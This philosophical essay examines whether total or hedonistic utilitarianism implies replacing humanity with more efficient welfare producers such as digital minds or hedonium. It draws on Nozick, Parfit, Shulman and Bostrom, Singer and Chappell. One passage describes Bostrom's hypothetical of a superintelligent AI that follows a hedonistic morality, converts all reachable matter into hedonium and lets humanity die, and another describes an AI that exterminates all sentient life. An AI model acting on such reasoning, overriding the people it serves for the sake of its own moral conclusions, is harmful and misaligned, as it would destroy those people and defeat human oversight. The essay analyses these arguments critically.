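# Would utilitarians trade human existence for astronomical resources?

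## What is the proposed trade, and why would a utilitarian consider it?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that rank acts by the welfare they produce. Humans use up food, land and sunlight, and in a spacefaring future would perhaps use up whole planets and stars. If some other kind of being could turn the same matter and energy into much more welfare, then keeping a human alive would mean giving up that additional welfare. Some versions of utilitarianism therefore seem to imply that humans should give way. Philosophers have known about this problem since the 1970s, when it was an objection to utilitarianism involving an imaginary creature. It now looks less hypothetical because software might one day have minds and the resources beyond Earth are very large.

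Welfare, or well-being, is whatever makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Total utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative leads to a larger total of welfare minus suffering. A new happy life adds to this total, just as improving an existing life does. Welfare counts equally regardless of who has it or what species they belong to.

This leaves open what counts as welfare. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a being and only pain is bad for it. Other accounts count satisfied desires, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. Hedonism produces the starkest version of the problem, because if only pleasure counts, the best use of a kilogram of matter is whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure. Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources is called hedonium. It need not think, remember anything or care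 about anyone, unless pleasure itself requires these things.

A less alien candidate is the super-beneficiary, a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) introduced the term and lists nine ways in which a digital mind, one that runs as software, might qualify. Some of these depend on little more than the economics of computing. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program almost at once, and a program doesn't need housing or clean air. In the paper's example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life in total. If a month is worth about as much to a digital mind as to a human, a total utilitarian who gives the energy to the human forgoes more than 99% of the welfare it could have produced.

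Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that a humanlike digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a brain, perhaps millions, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. A faster mind needs more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to its speed. But a digital mind could keep using extra resources to experience more life, whereas one human can gain only so much from them.

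### The utility monster

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more utility (roughly, welfare) from any sacrifice than the people who make the sacrifice lose. Utilitarianism ordinarily favours sharing, because a loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than for a full one, but the monster is never full. Total utilitarianism therefore seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", as Nozick wrote in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. He considered this plainly unacceptable.

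One might reply that nobody can picture such a creature, so our horror at it is poor evidence against anything. Derek Parfit granted part of this in 1984, when he said he thought it was difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But in the utilitarian sum, a million lives with one unit of welfare each equal one life with a million units. A large enough population can therefore replace the one huge beneficiary, and we can conceive without difficulty of a very large number of beings who each have a good life of a familiar kind.

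A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur this difference. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet the first route they describe is the ease of copying digital minds, which gives weight to a crowd and not to any member of it. This seems right as a point about definitions. The distinction makes no difference to a total utilitarian, but it could matter a good deal to someone who holds that many modest claims never add up to outweigh one person's life, since that objection works against Parfit's crowd but not against Nozick's monster.

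### Two trades under one name

Talk of "trading" humanity for the resources of the universe covers two quite different proposals.

In one version of the trade, all resources go to beings with more welfare than humans. Humans lose resources or control to those beings (displacement) or, in the extreme case, die or are left to die (replacement). This is a trade only in the sense that a single chooser gives up one thing to get something better, without asking the humans. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian view implies, assuming everyone complies with it, that we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish unless humans are still useful as a means. They present this as an implication of the view and do not recommend it.

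The other proposal is a bargain in which the utilitarians are the ones who give something up. Humans keep a region such as Earth, the Solar System or the Milky Way, and everything outside it is used to produce as much welfare as possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They find the split attractive because it comes close to the best available outcome by either side's standard.

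Total utilitarianism seems to require replacing humans if they turn resources into welfare less efficiently than their replacements would. Setting aside a reserve for humans would then reduce total welfare, even if only slightly, so a total utilitarian would need some further reason to agree to it, such as doubt about the theory or the need for human cooperation.

### The size of the prize

The resources at stake are what writers on the long-term future call the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Nick Bostrom estimated the value of part of it in 2003. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion (10^13) stars, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17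 operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, about 10^29 potential lives are lost for every second the supercluster goes unused. Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star instead of simulated people, and still got a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second. Both calculations assume that the lives would be worth living.

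Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a total number of lives, whereas the earlier work gave a rate. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, the endowment would allow at least 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 human lives run as emulations, which are software that reproduces the workings of a human brain. That comes to 10^27 operations per life, within a factor of about three of the older assumption of 10^17 operations per second for a century.

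The book also estimates the number of possible biological human lives, assuming that one star in ten has a planet that humans could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people at any time for a billion years, each living for a century. With 10^20 stars, this gives 10^35 lives. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same total and reports Bostrom's range for the number of stars within reach as 10^18 to 10^20.

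The estimate of how much computation a brain performs is rough. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10^16 operations per second. It calls this standard estimate "handwavy" and questions whether 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse. Still, if a mind needed a thousand times more computation than Bostrom supposed, the figure of 10^58 would fall only to 10^55.

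More recent astronomical work gives a larger number of stars. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today, not even light, can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The distance is better established than the count. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both place this horizon at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light). Ord calculated 17.5 billion galaxies from a published estimate of galaxies per unit of volume, then rounded to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog essay whose author disclaims expertise in physics,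 gives a less well-documented figure of one to ten billion.

Twenty billion galaxies is the limit for travel at the speed of light. The reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the speed, so ships averaging a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that much higher speeds are feasible. They describe self-copying probes that would travel at 50%, 80% or 99% of the speed of light, depending on whether fission, fusion or antimatter rockets slow them down on arrival. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin colonising the whole reachable universe. At 50% of light speed, one eighth of Ord's galaxies, or about 2.5 billion, remain in range. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and build everything else from the material there. Nobody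 has built anything like this, and the argument that it is possible relies on the fact that acorns and bacteria do something similar.

All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. DESI, a survey that maps galaxies to measure the expansion, has found hints that dark energy changes over time, although UC Santa Cruz (2025) reported that the evidence fell short of "5 sigma", the usual threshold for a discovery in physics. The first dark energy results from the full five years of observation should arrive in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. Ord considers the alternatives. If the expansion keeps accelerating but less sharply, the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If it stops accelerating, there may be no limit on how many galaxies a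 civilisation could reach, though much of the matter may have decayed before anyone arrives. If dark energy is stronger than the standard model assumes, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time to act.

A civilisation may also be unable to use much of the matter it can reach. On Ord's figures, about 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma spread very thinly between the galaxies. Stars give off less than a thousandth of their mass as light, though matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass that way. Computers need less energy to erase a bit of information in colder surroundings, so a civilisation that waited for the universe to cool might get vastly more computation from the same fuel, if hardware could work at such temperatures. Ord's limits are for an otherwise lifeless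 universe, and other civilisations may already hold part of ours.

The exponents are rough and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. That matters less to the utilitarian argument than whether computation can support welfare, because there are only about 10^10 people now alive to weigh against these future lives. Nearly all of the 10^23-fold gap between Bostrom's 10^35 biological lives and his 10^58 emulated ones depends on the assumption that it can. Shulman and Bostrom also make this assumption, saying in a footnote that they take a suitably designed AI to be capable of consciousness. If they are wrong, then on a hedonistic account a computer wrapped around a star would contain no welfare.

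The smaller figure would still give a utilitarian an overwhelming reason to want the galaxies settled. It would give much less reason to want non-humans to settle them, since the 10^35 lives are human lives. Bostrom used his 2003 figures to argue for protecting the future of intelligent life from Earth. The case for replacing humans depends on beings that get more out of their resources than an ordinary human does, whether living in a body or in software, and neither of his estimates includes such beings.

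## Does hedonistic utilitarianism favour replacing humanity?

The case for replacing humans rests on a claim about killing as well as on one about efficiency. Someone who accepts both hedonism and total utilitarianism can argue as follows:

1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good for a being and pain is the only thing that is bad for it. Nothing else makes an outcome better or worse.
2. An act is right if and only if no alternative leads to a larger sum of pleasure minus pain. It makes no difference who feels the pleasure, or whether that being exists yet.
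3. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Some other arrangement of the same matter and energy would produce more.
4. Killing is bad only because of the pleasure it prevents and the pain it causes.
5. Therefore, if someone could replace humanity with a more efficient arrangement, and nothing else they could do would lead to a larger sum, it would be right to do so and wrong not to.

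The statement about killing follows from the claim that only pleasure and pain count, because a death can then change the total only by ending or preventing them, or by causing them in others. The statement is listed separately because critics often object to it. The conclusion also assumes that the fear, conflict and risk of failure involved in replacing humanity would not outweigh the gain. In practice they might, but a hedonistic utilitarian would still have to agree that a successful replacement would be better.

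Bostrom describes such a replacement in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Suppose programmers tell a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism turns out to be the correct morality. The AI might then follow its instructions by converting everything it can reach into hedonium, perhaps by building computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and running whatever computations give rise to pleasure. Humans would probably all die, because "simulating any existing human brain is not the most efficient way of producing pleasure". Moving people into software wouldn't save them, since the same hardware could run something more pleasurable. Bostrom would rather the AI spared the Milky Way, and he accepts that this preference conflicts with the morality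 he has imagined.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, simple utilitarianism implies that we should hand over all our resources to super-beneficiaries who already exist and let humanity perish. Hedonium, however, doesn't exist, so someone would first have to decide to make it. Many people think we owe something to existing beings but nothing to beings we could choose not to create. A total utilitarian can't make this distinction, because pleasure adds the same amount to the total whether or not the being who feels it already exists.

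The present population counts for very little in a total like this. Bostrom's more cautious figure from 2003 is over 10^13 lives lost per second of delay in colonisation. Eight billion divided by 10^13 is 0.0008, so the lives of everyone on Earth are worth less than a thousandth of a second of delay. With simulated people in place of biological ones, the figure is less than 10^-19 seconds. Both figures overstate the loss, since Bostrom counts whole lives and most people have already lived part of theirs. The total would be higher if killing people sped up colonisation by even a millisecond, though the comparison gives no reason to think it would.

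The argument also applies to much smaller gains. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings. These might be genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines, and they might never leave the planet. Total future welfare rises, perhaps only slightly. Total utilitarianism requires the replacement even if the gain amounts to one extra pleasant afternoon over the whole of the future, provided nothing better is available. If the totals are equal, replacement is optional. Dale Jamieson described a similar case in 1984, in which someone painlessly kills everyone and equally happy people take their place.

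How well humans are doing also makes no difference. In Suboptimal Paradise, another of Knutsson's cases, people in a world without suffering die, and their replacements have slightly more total welfare. The new world may contain more suffering than the old one, as long as the additional pleasure outweighs it.

Some utilitarians find replacement attractive. Knutsson translates a passage by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who asks why we would not step down in favour of beings who are wiser and more peaceful than us and enjoy life more. Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". He writes of replacing humans, not killing them, and may have in mind a gradual and peaceful process, which makes the idea much more appealing. For a hedonistic utilitarian, however, the choice between a gradual and a sudden handover depends only on their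 effects. A gradual handover would cause less fear and resistance, but humans would go on using the resources for longer.

### Are human brains a poor way to make pleasure?

Shulman and Bostrom base their case mainly on how our brains evolved. Pleasure and pain evolved because they led our ancestors to leave more offspring, rather than because they made them happy. We enjoy food much less once we are full, we get bored with pleasant things or build up a tolerance to them, and not everyone can enjoy being above everyone else. Someone designing a mind from scratch could leave out these limits.

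More speculatively, they suggest that our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating matters nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore have favoured pains that are more intense, second for second, than any pleasure. An engineered mind, however, might feel pleasures as good as the worst torture is bad.

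It would also be a coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, a huge number of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Human size would be ideal only if this relationship changed abruptly at around our scale. Even then, much of the brain seems to contribute little to welfare. For example, much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as anyone else.

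Improving humans instead of replacing them would probably not be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, even if the point about intense pleasures is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom expect that advanced technology could make people much happier than they are now. But they think altering a living brain may be harder than designing a new mind, and that sufficiently radical changes might destroy the identity of the person they were meant to benefit. A blissful human would also still need food and somewhere to live. Humans would be the most efficient option only if every alternative were worse than a human brain, and nothing about our evolution makes that likely.

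The case for replacing humanity assumes that the best achievable balance of pleasure over pain is positive. Haggstrom considers the possibility that every sentient being has more suffering than pleasure. The best possible total would then be zero, and an AI with hedonistic utilitarian values would try to exterminate all sentient life and put nothing in its place. He and many others report being mostly happy, but he thinks evolution may have deluded us about this. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that engineers could build minds without the painful parts, those minds wouldn't have more suffering than pleasure, but we still could.

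### Could a computer feel anything?

Shulman and Bostrom assume without argument that an AI could be conscious. This is a natural assumption for anyone who thinks experience depends on which computations a system performs. Others think experience depends on something particular to living brains or bodies. If they are right, a perfect simulation of a person enjoying a meal would contain no enjoyment.

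Shulman and Bostrom borrow a principle from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This doesn't settle the matter, because we can apply the principle only if we know that the experience is the same, and whether a computer can have the same experience as a person is in dispute.

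Hedonium would be an especially hard case because it need not be able to report anything, whereas a digital mind could at least tell us that it was happy, even if that report might be unreliable. Whoever made hedonium would have to rely entirely on a theory of consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. If one of these theories is true, hedonium could take very few resources to make, but one could just as reasonably conclude from this implication that the theories are wrong.

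If computers can't feel, killing everyone to fill the universe with computronium would be a catastrophe by the hedonist's own standard, because no pleasure would remain. But the argument for replacing humanity would still apply to biological replacements. Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, gives an example that needs no new technology. If it is good to create happy beings, and we have no reason to prefer happy people to other happy beings, then we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small happy animals, such as mice. Singer presents this as a problem for people who defend eating meat on the grounds that farming gives animals happy lives. The example assumes that mice get more pleasure than humans from the same amount of food, which nobody knows how to measure.

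Doubt about whether computers can feel also gives utilitarians little reason to keep humans if they go by expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Bostrom estimates that emulated lives could outnumber biological ones by 10^23 to one. If the two kinds of life would be equally good, filling the universe with emulations has the higher expected value unless the chance that they can feel is below one in 10^23. Being that confident that emulations can't feel seems hard to justify.

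The same reasoning does give a utilitarian a strong reason to investigate first. If planets stay inhabited for a billion years, as Bostrom assumes, a century spent studying consciousness would take about one ten-millionth of that time, whereas a mistake about consciousness could eliminate all the value of the future. Waiting would be worthwhile if the research had more than a one in ten million chance of preventing such a mistake, ignoring the galaxies that move out of reach in the meantime. Humans would survive for as long as the research took.

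### Is maximal pleasure the same as many happy lives?

Bostrom's estimates count lives rather than pleasure, which is what hedonists value. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, argues that lives and pleasure occur together now only because the beings that feel pleasure also have lives, with memories and plans. Once engineers can produce pleasure in other ways, the most efficient way may not involve anything like a life.

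One example in the essay is a simulation of someone who is about to propose to his girlfriend and then hears her say yes. It would probably be much more efficient to run that moment over and over than to simulate the whole relationship each time. Simulating people who know each other might also be inefficient. If a thousand simulated people all know each other, each needs a mental model of 999 others, which makes nearly a million models. A thousand castaways on separate islands would only need to keep track of things like trees and rocks. Even if the castaways were less happy, the same computing power might support so many more of them that a hedonist would have to choose them. In the essay's most extreme case, the best use of the universe is to repeat, as many times as possible, the experience of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold.

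A hedonist might reply that this could never happen, because a being can feel pleasure only if it is conscious, and perhaps it can be conscious only if it has beliefs, makes plans or is aware of itself as existing over time. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* answers with an analogy. Suppose someone claims that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but agrees that we should not maximise it if doing so would make people worse off. That person evidently cares about something other than GDP, even if that situation never arises. In the same way, someone who would refuse to fill the universe with butterfly experiences, even if that produced the most pleasure, doesn't really believe that pleasure is all that matters.

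This argument gives people who would refuse the butterflies a good reason to reject hedonism. It gives no such reason to a hedonist who would accept them, and the essay contains little against that position except that it seems absurd.

A utilitarian who refused to replace humanity with butterflies would still have reason to replace it with something else. They could say that pleasure counts only when it is part of something like a human life. The essay accepts this amendment as an answer to its worry, though it warns that such a rule might also exclude the pleasures of some animals. But the essay also allows that simulated happy lives might be good, and those would probably still need fewer resources than ours. The amended theory would then favour replacing us with simulated people who have friends and make works of art. Many of us would prefer this future to one full of butterfly experiences,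 but we would die in either case.

### Does the theory treat people as containers?

The claim that killing is bad only for its effects on pleasure and pain prompts an old complaint that utilitarians treat people as mere containers of value. Singer traces the idea behind this complaint to Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Stephen's point was that meat eaters cause pigs to exist as well as to die. On this view, if a farmer kills one pig and breeds another with an equally pleasant life, the new pig makes up for the loss of the old one.

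Singer calls this the replaceability argument, and says that utilitarians who count the pleasure of beings they could create must accept it in principle. On this view, sentient beings are like vessels for something valuable, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can be poured into another without spilling any. He cautions against taking the metaphor too seriously, since pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist outside a conscious being.

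Singer tries to exempt self-aware beings from replacement by appealing to their desire to go on living, but a hedonist can't do this, because hedonism doesn't value satisfying a desire for its own sake. In *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, McMahan (2025) explains that on a hedonistic view people are as replaceable as pigs, since a happier successor's pleasure can outweigh the pleasure the victim loses. Singer later became a hedonist. In *A Critique of Singer's Arguments against Killing (Human or Non-human) Self-conscious Animals*, Zuolo (2016) argues that Singer's case against killing self-conscious beings fails on hedonism too.

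The philosopher Tom Regan used the container metaphor to object that utilitarians value individuals in the wrong way, merely as receptacles for pleasure. Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, replies that a pleasure is a state of an individual, so anyone who values the pleasure also values the individual. That may be true, but it gives no reason to keep one individual in existence when another could have the same pleasure.

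In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell gives a more developed reply, which begins with why pleasure is good. A utilitarian can hold that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. Another kind of utilitarian thinks it is simply good for the universe to contain pleasure, and that people are just where it occurs, a view Chappell agrees is perverse. If the first utilitarian became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob, she would no longer want to relieve it for its own sake, whereas the second still would.

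A worry remains that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people. Total welfare is the same whichever person she saves, so she feels as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. She seems to be making a serious moral mistake. Chappell thinks her mistake is to have only one ultimate aim, the largest total, and to treat each person's welfare as a means to it. A better utilitarian would care about each person's welfare separately, so she would be torn over whom to save and would regret the other's death for that person's sake.

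In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the view Chappell criticises is a straw man. Total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so Lazar doubts that anyone could value the total for its own sake and each person's welfare only as a means. An example in *Value Receptacles* suggests that this is possible. Chappell doesn't care whether his left or right foot is massaged, if both would be equally pleasant, because each pleasure matters to him only as part of a total. Connie sees people in the same way, and each person's welfare matters to her only as part of total welfare.

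Chappell's reply shows that utilitarians can grieve for the people they sacrifice, but it doesn't imply that they should sacrifice people less often. A utilitarian who values eight billion people separately must also give weight to each of the beings who could replace them, and their combined welfare is larger. Chappell accepts that a harm to one person can be regrettable even when it is right to cause it for a greater benefit to others. A commenter on a blog post by Chappell (2009) put the point more generally, writing that people "may be replaceable without being (mere) receptacles", and Chappell agreed.

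The two sides differ because the replacements don't exist yet. Chappell concedes that we can't value a merely possible person for that person's own sake, but thinks we can still want them to exist for the sake of the world. So if humans die, there are particular people to mourn, whereas if nobody creates the replacements, no one has missed out. This affects what we should regret, but it doesn't change the sum. Chappell leaves open whether we should favour actual people over happier new ones, and says only that utilitarians can respect people as individuals without doing so.

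Chappell also suggests that death is bad partly because it interrupts a person's plans and projects, and not only because it prevents good experiences. If this interruption is bad enough, it could outweigh the slight gain in pleasure from replacing someone with a marginally happier substitute, and the same reasoning would apply to Suboptimal Earth. But a utilitarian who says this is no longer a hedonist, because they count a thwarted plan as bad even if nobody feels anything.

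The additional badness would also have to be enormous to matter on a cosmic scale. Suppose each death were as bad as the loss of a million whole lives. Eight billion deaths would then be as bad as losing 8 × 10^15 lives, which is about how many are lost in 13 minutes of delay at Bostrom's cautious rate. A slow replacement could also avoid most of this badness. If people stopped having children but were otherwise free to live out their lives, humanity would end in about a century without anyone being killed, and only plans that depended on later generations would fail.

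## Do other accounts of welfare give a different answer?

A utilitarian might hope to avoid trading away human existence by rejecting hedonism. Many philosophers do reject it, often because of another of Nozick's thought experiments, the experience machine. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would never know they weren't real. You could feel sure you had written a great novel without writing a word. Many people wouldn't plug in, which suggests they think welfare involves more than how life feels.

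The usual alternatives to hedonism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, are desire theories and objective-list theories. Desire theories, also called preference-satisfaction accounts, hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If you want to write a novel, a machine that only makes you feel as if you had written one doesn't satisfy that desire. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for you even if you don't want or enjoy them. A related view, often called perfectionism, holds that welfare consists in flourishing, meaning developing and exercising the capacities central to your nature.

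A total utilitarian can adopt any of these accounts and still maximise total welfare. Whether doing so still favours replacing humans depends on which of the nine routes Shulman and Bostrom list apply under the chosen account.

| Route | How a digital mind would get more welfare from resources | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Anyone with hardware can copy it almost at once | Any account |
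| Cost of living | It needs less energy, and no housing or clean air | Any account |
| Subjective speed | It fits more life into each calendar year | Any account, if experienced time is what counts |
| Hedonic skew | It spends more of its time in pleasant states | Hedonism |
| Hedonic range | It feels pleasures more intense than any human can | Hedonism |
| Cheap preferences | It wants things that are easy to provide | Preference satisfaction |
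| Strong preferences | It wants things more strongly than any human does | Preference satisfaction |
| Objective goods and flourishing | It knows more, achieves more or fulfils its nature more completely | Objective lists and flourishing |
| Mind scale | It has whatever size yields the most welfare for its cost | Any account, though the best size may differ |

The two hedonic routes also matter on any objective list that includes pleasure.

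How fast digital minds can reproduce and how little energy they need hardly depend on what welfare is. Suppose friendship were the only good. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the energy for a month of human life could support 120 months of friendship between digital minds, compared with one month between humans. For the human life to be the better use of that energy, a month of it would have to contain more than 120 times as much of whatever is good as a month of digital life. The ratio is only an illustration, but an account of welfare on which utilitarians wouldn't trade away human existence has to imply either that digital minds can't have the important goods or that humans have vastly more of them.

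The claim that a mind gains more welfare by running faster is less secure. Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025), a survey of experts, reports the suggestion that welfare might depend on clock time, in which case running faster would gain nothing. Desire theorists have a further reason for doubt, because a fast mind that wants a forest to grow back has to wait as many calendar years as a slow one and experiences far more waiting.

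### Why would human-sized minds be best?

The argument that human-sized minds are unlikely to be the most efficient applies to any kind of welfare, and a formula makes it more precise. Suppose a mind that costs c units of resources has c^a units of welfare, where a measures how quickly welfare rises with cost. A budget of B pays for B/c such minds, so their total welfare is:

B/c × c^a = B × c^(a−1)

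Here a mind's welfare is the amount of resources it uses, raised to the power a. For the same total resources, smaller minds give more welfare if a is less than 1, larger minds give more if a is greater than 1, and size makes no difference if a is exactly 1. For example, a hundred minds using 1 unit each have 100 units of welfare between them whatever a is, whereas one mind using 100 units has 10 if a is 0.5 and 10,000 if a is 2. Human-sized minds are best only if a is above 1 for minds smaller than ours and below 1 for larger ones. Shulman and Bostrom allow that this would be less of a coincidence if we defined welfare in terms of human experience or human nature.

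If small minds are best, insects may already matter more in total than humans do. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) considers the view that we owe each being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences like pleasure and pain. If an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, the roughly 10^19 insects alive count for as much as 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the present population. One author is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principle. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) is named after the implication that we should create large populations of small animals instead of small populations of large ones.

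Rejecting simple hedonism weakens the case for replacing humans with very small minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul waiting in heaven must choose between eighty fulfilling years as a human and life as a barely sentient oyster, which has faint pleasures and can live as long as the soul likes. A simple hedonist must say that the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. If they are right because welfare requires knowledge or friendship, a mind must reach some minimum size to have any welfare. That would exclude oysters and probably hedonium, but utilitarians would still have to compare humans with every mind above the minimum, including software that thinks as well as we do and needs fewer resources to run.

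Some experts also doubt that giant minds would account for much welfare. Caviola and Saad asked experts to suppose that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital welfare ten years later would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%. Some doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, or would have a commercial reason to, but those doubts have little bearing on the distant future. Another doubt was that more computing power might produce cleverer behaviour without a proportional gain in welfare. But that would favour minds smaller than ours, so humans still wouldn't be the best use of resources.

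### Minds that want very little

Preference-satisfaction accounts allow for super-beneficiaries whose wishes are trivially easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a particular red button at least once.

Suppose a woman wants to live for another fifty years. At the exchange rate in Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy she would use could instead run 6,000 digital minds for a year each. Each mind has only one wish, that there be at least fourteen stars. Let each mind's satisfied wish add 1 to the total, and let the woman's wish to live, together with everything else she wants from those years, add W if she lives and subtract W if she dies. The total is W if she keeps the energy and 6,000 − W if the minds get it, so her life is the better use of the energy only if W is more than 3,000.

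That may seem plausible, since her wish matters a great deal to her and theirs are silly. But if a satisfied wish counts the same however long the mind lasts, someone could run each mind for a day instead of a year. The same energy would then run about 2.2 million minds, and W would have to be more than a million. The designers could also give each mind a hundred such wishes.

A preference-satisfaction account also weakens a defence that humans have under hedonism, which is doubt about whether computers can feel. On a widely held theory, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and software can meet that condition. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a simulated town whose residents are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a planning procedure. One resident,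 whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have desires, and that a being can have welfare without being conscious.

Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that a computer incapable of experience could have welfare. Their median estimate of the chance was 10%, though some said they had barely thought about the question. This matters because, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences. If such minds replaced us, a desire theorist might see an enormous gain in welfare, while a hedonist might see almost no welfare at all.

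### Which wishes should count?

An obvious response is that wishes about fourteen stars shouldn't count. Desire theorists have other reasons to be selective about which desires count. Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for more of it every morning. An addict could satisfy thousands of strong desires, yet nobody seems to have a reason to start taking it. One solution is to give priority to wishes about your life as a whole, such as the wish not to be an addict. This would favour the woman over minds with nothing but passing whims, but not over a mind whose deepest wish for its whole life is that there be enough stars.

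Some philosophers exclude unreasonable wishes. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If succeeding at this does her little good, fourteen stars presumably do little good for the minds that want them. But it is hard to say why her wish is unreasonable, since she isn't misinformed or hurting anyone. The natural answer is that counting grass isn't worth doing, but this relies on a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, as objective-list theories do.

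Excluding silly wishes might still not save humans. People reasonably want love, knowledge, company and achievement, and Shulman and Bostrom think virtual reality could easily provide close analogues of all of these. Some of the analogues would be fake, as someone who refuses the experience machine might object, but not all of them. Two digital minds who love each other in a virtual house really are in love, even if they wrongly believe the house is real.

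A restriction proposed by the philosopher Chris Heathwood could do more to weaken the case for replacing humans. He thinks satisfying a desire adds to welfare only if whoever has it is genuinely attracted to what they want, not just disposed to pursue it, as someone acting on a compulsion is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent could meet this condition if it acts by reasoning towards its basic goals. But if attraction has to be felt, a mind without feelings gains no welfare from having its desires satisfied, and the case for replacing humans again depends on whether computers can be conscious.

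### How strong is a wish?

The example of the woman and the star-minds assumed that we can express the strength of her wish as a multiple of theirs, but such a comparison is hard to define. Economists represent someone's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the option with the highest expected number. Multiplying all the numbers by a million changes none of the person's choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) explains that utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka.

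Adding a constant to all the numbers doesn't change anyone's choices either, and this may be the more serious problem for a total utilitarian. If each satisfied star-wish counts as 0 instead of 1, creating 6,000 minds with satisfied star-wishes adds nothing to the total. The minds' preferences don't determine which number is right.

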